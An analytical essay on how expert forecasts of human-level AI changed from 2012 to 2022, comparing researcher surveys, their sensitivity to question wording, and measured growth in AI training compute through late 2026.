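OpenAI began in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Its founders gave no date for human-level AI, writing in their announcement that it was hard to predict when it might come within reach. Starting a laboratory suggests they thought the chance of human-level AI justified spending a great deal of money, but they could have thought so whether they put that chance at 5% or 50%.

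Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and coauthor of both the AlexNet and AlphaGo papers, went further in public talks. In November 2018 he told a conference that, after reviewing six years of progress, OpenAI considered near-term AGI a serious possibility. The growth of training compute was central to his case. He gave no probability and had not published one before. He had already claimed in the 2012 AlexNet paper that results would improve with faster GPUs and more data, so by 2018 he may have been extending an old belief to more tasks rather than changing his mind.

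In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the chance that human labor would be obsolete at about 15% within 10 years and 35% within 20. Those figures make his view testable, but a single forecast can't show whether he had revised it.

### The doubters

Not everyone who was enthusiastic about GPUs expected advanced AI soon. Andrew Ng had co-written two of the early papers on training neural networks with graphics cards, yet he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky looked for a systematic argument for this view but did not find one.

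The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in November 2012, a month after AlexNet's win, that Hinton had built a better ladder, but "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He argued that deep learning had no good way to represent cause and effect or to draw logical conclusions. In a longer critique in January 2018, he added that networks needed far more examples than people do and often failed in situations that differed from their training data. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts.

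Later systems have weakened the argument about reasoning. Language models learned to work through problems in steps, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models have gone well beyond school competitions. In 2022 Marcus still told VentureBeat that there had been little progress on reasoning or on understanding language and causes, a judgment that later results have undermined. He can fairly point out that some successful systems are hybrids, such as AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with the much older technique of tree search.

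Marcus's point about data has held up better, since people still learn from much less data than neural networks do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, an apparent counterexample in 2020, could pick up many new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on hundreds of billions of words, over a thousand times what a child hears in ten years. The need for data held back progress less than Marcus expected, because developers could collect enormous amounts of text and programs such as AlphaGo Zero could make their own training data.

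A related objection was that neural networks only recognize patterns, while intelligence needs concepts and a model of the world. On this view, however far researchers scaled up the algorithms of 2017, they would still need new theory. Brundage made the point more precisely. The methods behind AlphaGo and the Atari programs were general, but each finished system was narrow. He thought work on building systems that are themselves general had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment".

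Language models changed that, since one trained model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. They still use the 2017 transformer design, so they needed fewer new ideas than many doubters expected, although developers have since added important training methods. But the linguist Emily Bender told VentureBeat in 2022 that 2012 had brought real breakthroughs in labeling images, and that any grander claim was "all hype". Yann LeCun saw progress accelerating but did not think larger models would be enough.

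### Would anything have settled it?

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would bring general agreement that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling out forms. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave.

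Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to argument until the end. He argued that experts judge how far away something is by how hard it feels with their current tools, and that it can feel just as hard two years before success as it does fifty years before. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, then helped to achieve it in 1903. Machine learning tools also improve quickly, and Yudkowsky guessed that one student could by then do in a week what had taken the whole research community in 2012.

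He also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, panelists named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader must work out what "it" refers to. The best programs then scored 50% to 60%. The Winograd forecast seems to have narrowly held, since programs reached about 90% later in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

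AlphaGo changed Yudkowsky's mind somewhat. He concluded that human learning was easier to match with "a ton of gradient descent and a zillion GPUs" than he had thought. But he did not claim to know that AGI was within ten years, and he pointed out that people could object that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked.

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the main survey of AI researchers, doubted that people need an alarm at all. Even fire alarms don't work that well. In one filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the group stayed in the room while an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking early, which makes it easier for others to speak. She thinks fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

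The reaction to AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky's claim that people would still argue about what a striking result meant. MIRI's staff took AlphaGo as a sign that AI needed fewer breakthroughs, while Brundage attributed part of its success to hardware, data and a large team. But Karnofsky and MIRI had revised their views without waiting for everyone to agree, which fits Grace's account better. The larger shift of 2023 also fits Grace's account better, because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio moved their predicted dates much earlier while many of their colleagues still disagreed.

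## 2012 to 2022: surveys of researchers barely move

If the success of deep learning had persuaded most AI researchers that advanced AI was close, their predicted dates for it should have moved earlier over the decade after 2012. Five surveys let us check this. Müller and Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a larger one from 2016. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a 2018 survey of conference attendees, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey of authors. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey.

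| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
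| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 attendees of three conferences | 40% | 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human | 2043 for 90%, 2068 for 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016 | 20% | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 17% | Same as in 2016 | 2059, later recalculated as 2060 |

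The 2018 response rate looks high because it counts only people who had already agreed to take part and given an email address.

The first date is the earliest, and the three surveys of conference authors all produced dates around 2060. The apparent lengthening of researchers' timelines after AlexNet is probably not real, and the timelines then appear to have stayed about the same.

### The first survey came just after AlexNet

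Müller and Bostrom sent their survey invitations between November 2012 and May 2013, starting about a month after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. The survey is therefore a poor baseline for opinion before deep learning, although many respondents may not yet have taken in the result.

The median date varied by group. It was 2040 for the 72 respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both the members of a Greek AI association and the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The AGI attendees supplied more than 40% of the responses, so they strongly influenced the overall median.

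Respondents also chose, from a list, the research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They could pick several.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
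| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 33% |

AlexNet had combined neural networks, fast hardware and a large dataset. In the months after the contest, more than a third of survey respondents favored each of these, but cognitive science still had more support.

People who think the question is confused may not answer such surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, to find out whether they expected HLMI later than respondents did. Only three answered, too few to tell, and the two from the most-cited list expected HLMI earlier than their group's median.

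### Why the 2016 date was later

The 2016 survey put the 50% date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom had. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that this seemed surprising after several years of progress in machine learning, but less so because her team had changed the definition of HLMI. They feared that people had read the older definition as a fairly low level of ability.

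Four of the 21 years in the gap come from how the researchers calculated the dates. Müller and Bostrom asked everyone for the year when HLMI would be 50% likely, and took the median answer. People who answered the same kind of question in 2016 gave a median of 40 years, which AI Impacts gives as 2057. The 2061 figure also includes people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and it averages fitted curves rather than taking the median answer.

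Another ten years of the difference may be due to who answered. People who publish at machine learning conferences resemble Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who said 2050, more than they resemble people who attend conferences on AGI. The comparison is rough because the most-cited authors were older and came from all of AI.

That leaves seven years to be explained by the change of definition and any real change of mind. Doing every task better and more cheaply than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, so the new definition should have added some years by itself. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a stricter definition can add. The typical respondent gave even odds that AI systems could do 90% of paid tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50.

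If the stricter definition also added 25 years in 2016, researchers had become about 18 years more optimistic since 2013, but the new wording hid the change. If it added only seven years, their views had not changed. The data don't show which is true, because none of these surveys asked the same people about both definitions.

The 2016 result does not seem to be unique to machine learning researchers. Grace and colleagues compare it with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked other researchers an almost identical question. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

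### Three more surveys, from 2018 to 2022

Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and at a meeting on human-level AI in Prague, which included the annual AGI conference. The typical respondent thought AI could already do about a fifth of the tasks people are paid for, and expected that share to reach 60% within ten years. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, the Prague attendees expected AI to be able to do 90% or 99% of these tasks in roughly half the time the Stockholm attendees did. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the forecast date depends heavily on how many respondents come from AGI conferences.

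A year later, Zhang and colleagues used a definition close to the 90% version from 2018 and got 2060 instead of 2043. Researchers are unlikely to have pushed back their forecasts by 17 years in one year. The 2018 survey included the Prague meeting and asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, whereas half of the 2019 respondents gave probabilities. Surveys held at nearly the same time can evidently differ by more than the changes that people try to infer from them.

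Zhang and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method for combining forecasts and got 2058 instead of 2061. That was two years earlier than the result of their own survey, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their definition was easier to meet than the one from 2016, so unchanged opinions should have produced an earlier date in their survey. If there was any trend between the two surveys, it was toward longer timelines.

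The 2022 survey allows the cleanest comparison with 2016, because it asked almost the same questions and surveyed authors from the same conferences. AI Impacts describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, since the forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted the 2059 date to 2060.

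Other forecasts in the same survey moved the other way, according to the comparison that Grace and colleagues published with their 2023 results.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 |

The full automation figures come from fewer people, 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the changes in them may be noise. Still, three of the four dates moved later, even though, in those six years, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without training on human games and language models grew much larger.

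### The same researchers, three years apart

Comparing different samples cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave forecasts that the researchers could match to their earlier ones. This group got the same definition and question format as in 2016, so changes in wording could not affect the comparison.

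Between 2016 and 2019, the panel's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas a shock from deep learning should have made it earlier. With only 49 people and widely scattered answers, chance could easily have produced the shift, and the main tests found no significant change. A separate test did find a significant change among those who had filled in probabilities (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time), but not among those who had filled in years (p = 0.86). One low value among several tests is weak evidence that timelines lengthened, and the panel provides no evidence that they shortened.

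Forecasts of narrower abilities did shift. Of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the 2019 respondents expected 13 earlier than the 2016 respondents had, even though they were forecasting when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public, not just when it would be feasible, as in 2016. The 50% date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the bestseller change. Each milestone had only about 36 forecasts, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the overall shift was real.

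In the 2019 answers, people who gave early dates for milestones such as writing novels and doing mathematics were no more likely to give an early date for human-level AI. Perhaps they thought the date would depend on the hardest remaining tasks, so that progress on other tasks hardly mattered.

The milestones also allow a small check on the forecasts' accuracy. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033. In March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that did. Their poker forecast was also about two years too late. Across all the milestones, however, their forecasts implied that about four would be met by the start of 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted two, though they note that nobody had tested recent language models on several of the others.

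### How the question changes the answer

These shifts are small compared with the effect of question wording. AI Impacts published the median answers from 2016 without any curve fitting. As in the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities.

| Event | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (within 40 years) |
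| Full automation of labor | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| All AI research automatable | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| All surgery automatable | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| All truck driving automatable | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |

The two columns should describe the same beliefs, but the answers in the right-hand column are more cautious. Researchers asked for a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for a probability typically gave it 30% by then. For AI research becoming automatable within 50 years, the first group typically gave a 50% chance and the second 10%.

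AI Impacts (2017) also found the effect among Mechanical Turk workers, so it is not specific to AI experts. It appeared again in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues reported that filling in years made timelines 57% shorter. But their regression used logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.57 means a wait about 43% shorter.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. Respondents who filled in probabilities gave a median chance of 10% for HLMI within 20 years, but 0.01% for full automation of labor. Respondents also expected AI research to become automatable ten years after HLMI, even though HLMI should already include the ability to do AI research.

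Adamczewski pools the two kinds of answer. By his calculation, quoted in the forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling avoids picking whichever question gives the more exciting date, but it mixes answers that contradict each other.

None of this matters much for tracking change, as long as the questions stay the same and enough people answer each version. The comparison between 2016 and 2022 meets those conditions better than any other in the decade.

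### What researchers thought drove progress

The surveys also asked indirectly how much computing had contributed. In 2016 each respondent got three of five scenarios in which the past decade had gone differently, and estimated how much less progress AI would have made in each. In the hardware scenario, respondents read that the cost of computing had fallen 20-fold in ten years and imagined that it had fallen only 5-fold, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The other scenarios halved an input directly. The 2022 survey repeated all five.

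| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort on datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers | 30% | 25% |

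Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought that slower progress in hardware would have reduced AI progress as much as slower progress in algorithms, and more than losing half of the researchers. Between 59 and 71 people answered each part, so differences of ten points mean little. The percentages are not shares of the credit, because the 2016 figures add up to 210% and the inputs overlap, since funding pays for both hardware and researchers.

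The scenarios also differ in severity. In the hardware scenario, a dollar at the end of the decade buys a quarter as much computing as it really did, while the funding scenario only halves the budget. The example answers were 75% and 20% for the hardware question, 50% and 20% for the one on researchers, and only 20% for the other three. Seeing 75% may have nudged people toward a higher estimate for hardware.

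A bigger limitation is that the question was about the price of computing, but the compute used in AI also grew for other reasons. A 20-fold fall in ten years means the price halved about every 28 months. If training compute doubled every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, it grew about 4,000-fold between 2010 and 2016. Most of that growth must have come from developers spending more, running more chips at once and training for longer. A respondent who believed scale explained everything could still have thought somewhat more expensive chips would have made only a modest difference.

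In the 2023 survey, the fall in computing costs alone ranked first, while algorithms and researcher effort ranked last. Algorithms had been level with hardware in 2016, so researchers may have come to give scale more credit. Grace and colleagues caution against reading too much into this, because they think the five estimates are close enough to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

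Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about compute more directly, showing respondents OpenAI's chart of training compute doubling about every three and a half months. Respondents collectively gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years. That would have multiplied training compute by about 20 billion, so probably few respondents worked out what they were predicting. Just over half also thought that giving every researcher unlimited computing power would at least double the pace of progress. These questions came after the forecasts, so the chart could not have influenced the timelines people gave.

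### Changes the surveys could have missed

No one asked a large group of researchers the same question before and after AlexNet. The closest comparison is between two Oxford conferences. Attendees in 2011 gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, and AGI conference attendees in December 2012 gave 2040 for "high-level machine intelligence". The ten-year difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because the wording was different, the 2011 poll was tiny, and attendees of another AGI conference had already given similar dates in 2009.

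The group surveyed also changed. The organizers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,300 in 2022, after setting aside roughly half of the eligible authors for a different survey. Many of the newcomers had joined a field that already relied on deep learning, so they had no earlier forecast to revise. The average could therefore have stayed stable even if veterans changed their forecasts, because newcomers' forecasts could have offset the change.

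The overall forecast also depends on where respondents studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. Moving ten percentage points of the sample from one group to the other could change the overall date by about four years, more than it changed between 2016 and 2022.

Even with these caveats, the surveys would probably have shown a large, general shift toward short timelines between 2016 and 2022, but the change of definition could have hidden a shift between 2012 and 2016.

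Researchers had noticed that the field was moving faster. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. The median career was six years long, so the typical respondent's second half began in about 2013. Two-thirds said the second half was faster, and a tenth said the first. As a group, they still gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years.

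## From 2018: measuring the growth of training compute

While researchers' forecasts barely moved, the compute used to train the leading AI systems grew more than a million-fold in ten years. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the first half of that growth in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), and found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Researchers have since disputed this rate, how long it can last and what it implies for AI timelines.

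### Fifteen systems and eighteen doublings

OpenAI's chart shows 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that used a lot of computation for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. They used the same two methods as for AlexNet, counting operations when they could. In the worked examples that use both methods, the estimates differ by at most 40%.

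A few estimates needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, OpenAI started from the training time of a smaller version and multiplied it by 32, because the final version needed between 10 and 100 times as much computation. The counting rules were also a little inconsistent. OpenAI left out ensembles, such as the five networks behind AlexNet's 16.4% score, but counted all 12,800 networks trained by Neural Architecture Search, a program that looks for good network designs.

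OpenAI's main result is that AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, which is slightly more than 18 doublings (18 doublings give 262,144). AlexNet won its contest in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero appeared 61 months later, in October 2017, so computation doubled every 3.4 months on average. OpenAI compares this with a 7-fold rise at the pace of Moore's law, but doubling every two years gives only a 6-fold rise in 61 months. A 7-fold rise takes about 67 months, which is roughly the time from AlexNet to the publication of the analysis.

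OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three. If the figure for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would be 3.1 or 3.7 months. Errors of this size affect the doubling time only slightly, and much less than the choice of systems does.

### More chips, and the years before 2012

OpenAI thought that using more chips had contributed more to the growth in training compute than using faster ones. Its figures for Neural Architecture Search, which was published about four years after AlexNet, show how large the difference could be.

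| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400 |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5 |
| Top speed of each GPU, in trillions of FLOP/s | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Petaflop/s-days | 0.0057 | 31 | 5,400 |

This is an extreme case, because separate networks can train on separate chips. Spreading one network's training over many chips is harder. From 2014 to 2016, according to OpenAI, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways around this limit, such as processing far more examples between updates to the weights, or having many copies of a program play games against each other.

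In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959. Their training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, and the booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on this trend. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account, in which the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed flat from 1960 to 1990. But OpenAI added only about ten systems, chose famous ones and claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten, so its data can't rule out a long period without growth.

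### Could anyone afford it?

Two months after the original analysis, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how soon the trend would become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, depending on the price series. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

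Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He supposed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak. On these assumptions, companies would hit their limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. If specialized chips made computation another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last about ten years in all. (Carey's formula treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year, which makes these periods 7% to 9% too long.)

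Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by the end of those five years no company could have paid for the compute.

Carey also asked which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of childhood. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the brain's computing speed, and their median of 10^18 FLOP/s gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The figure Carey took from Moravec gives only about 200, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded with 1,860. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would pass the median milestone within 3.5 years, by about the start of 2022. The largest known training run, Grok 4's in July 2025, used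 just under 6 million petaflop/s-days.

Carey did not say that this milestone would be enough for human-level AI. The comparison assumes a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and AI systems seemed to learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or roughly 300 years of play at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for 300 years would require another 14 months of compute growth at the 2018 rate. Simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems was many decades away.

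### An argument for longer timelines

Brockman also used the trend to argue that AGI in the near term was plausible. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If computation had grown faster than people realized, each increase must have achieved less than they thought. For example, someone might have attributed the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to a 7-fold increase in computation, or fewer than three doublings. On learning that it took 18 doublings, they should cut their estimate of what each doubling achieves by about 85%.

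Such fast growth was also less likely to last, so Garfinkel expected AI progress to slow fairly soon unless there were major changes. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, observers usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

The argument is weaker for someone who already has an estimate of how much computation advanced AI needs, perhaps one based on the brain. For that person, faster growth brings the arrival of advanced AI closer, say from ten years away to five. Garfinkel accepted this but thought it very difficult to show both that the estimate was right and that having that much computation would be nearly enough to produce advanced AI.

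Garfinkel was right that the chart alone gave little indication of how near AGI was. But his forecast depended on the growth in training compute running out. That growth soon fell below the 2018 rate but remained far faster than Moore's law, and AI progress did not slow down as he had expected.

### The stall after AlphaGo Zero

The largest training runs almost stopped growing for a while. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation they used doubled less than once in the three years from 2018, compared with about ten times in the previous three. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier rate, computation would have doubled about nine times in the 31 months between them, rising more than 500-fold. Lyzhov estimated that an experiment on the trend line in 2021 would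 need about 100 times GPT-3's computation and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. This was correct for the 3.4-month rate, but the stall looks so severe partly because AlphaGo Zero was an unusual starting point. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* explains that most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into simulating games to produce its own training data. Other kinds of model were still far smaller in 2017 and had room to grow.

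### Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI's original 15. To be included, a system had to learn from data, have published experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance through a paper cited more than 1,000 times. They removed a few systems trained with unusually little computation and fitted three trends to the rest.

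| Systems | Number fitted | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| All but the very largest, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
| The very largest, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

The growth of training compute seems to have accelerated around 2010, before AlexNet, though AlexNet later led many people to scale up their networks. Sevilla and colleagues point to earlier networks trained on GPUs, including those of Raina and Cireşan, and to speech researchers who took up deep learning between 2009 and 2012. They found no sudden jump in compute when the faster trend began, and starting that trend in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its slope.

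The separate trend for very large systems is less certain. It begins with AlphaGo in late 2015, at 100 to 1,000 times the computation used by ordinary milestone systems. Sevilla and colleagues attribute it to companies with much bigger budgets. But they first picked out these systems by eye, then found a statistical threshold that would select them. Moving the threshold changes the doubling times little, but they say other readings of the data are possible.

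In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues say that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Doubling every six months for twelve years would multiply it by only about 17 million, which is about 600 times less. Treating the largest systems separately helps explain the difference, because the gap between ordinary milestones and the largest corporate projects is also about that size.

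### Why the choice of models matters so much

The estimated growth rate can differ by a factor of two or more depending on which systems and years are included. Some of the figures below are Epoch AI's yearly growth rates converted into doubling times.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months |
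| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, the same without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 3.7 months |

The first two rows nearly agree, so the main problem with OpenAI's analysis was the period it covered rather than its small sample. The period started with a network trained on two gaming GPUs and ended just after DeepMind had begun spending heavily on Go.

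In Sevilla and colleagues' data, the choice of period strongly affects the fitted doubling time. It is 3.7 months up to AlphaZero in December 2017 and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the whole period, which is slower than either part. The earlier period ends with a cluster of very large systems, which steepens its fitted line. That line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the later one starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10^19, so a single line through all the points is flatter than both.

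Language models show a high growth rate for a similar reason. They started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around the time of GPT-3, in mid-2020. After that, the training compute of the largest language models grew about 5-fold a year.

Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 the whole field may have been catching up with available hardware. Experiments were small compared with the computers that already existed, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of them. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the stall that Lyzhov found. If it is right, the 3.4-month doubling time reflected a one-time catch-up, and nobody should have extrapolated it very far.

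The slower rates have worked better for forecasting. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4-fold a year would predict 1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and 5-fold a year would predict 3 × 10^25. Doubling every 3.4 months would predict 3 × 10^26, which is 15 times Epoch AI's estimate. This test favors the slower rates, because GPT-4 was among the data used to estimate the 4-fold and 5-fold rates. Using only systems released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year, which would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

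### Chips, time and money

For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI has separated three sources of growth.

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the three rates multiply. Their product is 3.6-fold a year, lower than the 4.2-fold annual growth in total training compute, mainly because some models lack data on at least one source of growth. Among the five largest models at each date, the use of more chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

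Price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, is a better measure of what hardware contributed than chip speed alone, because a faster chip helps less if it also costs more. Estimates of the doubling time for price-performance vary with the hardware and the period.

- Carey's two price series from 2018 imply doublings every 1.2 years over the previous quarter-century, but only every 3.7 years in recent data.
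- For GPUs used in machine learning, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling time of about two years. Less precise number formats, which let a chip do more calculations at once, added up to a further factor of ten.
- For Nvidia's data center GPUs, Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years and the release price every 5.03 years. Together these imply that price-performance doubled every two years.
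- Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, a doubling every 1.7 years. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Some work has sped up less than these gains suggest. Del Sozzo and Fleming found that memory size and the speed of reading from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Newer chips can therefore spend more of their time waiting for data, as early GPUs did.

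GPU price-performance has improved at about the pace of Moore's law or a little faster, except in Carey's slower series. Switching to GPUs gave neural networks a large one-time gain, but since then cheaper chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Higher spending by developers explains most of the rest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in cost at 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a 49% yearly gain in price-performance, that accounts for compute growth of about 5-fold a year.

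### Growth up to November 2026

Epoch AI's update of November 5, 2026 estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. The trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over those years.

The evidence for the last year or so is thin, because developers now publish less about their largest models. Training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much computation as training GPT-3 a little over five years earlier, an average growth of 4.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs had grown 5-fold a year from GPT-3 until November 2026, they would have reached about 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any run has been that large.

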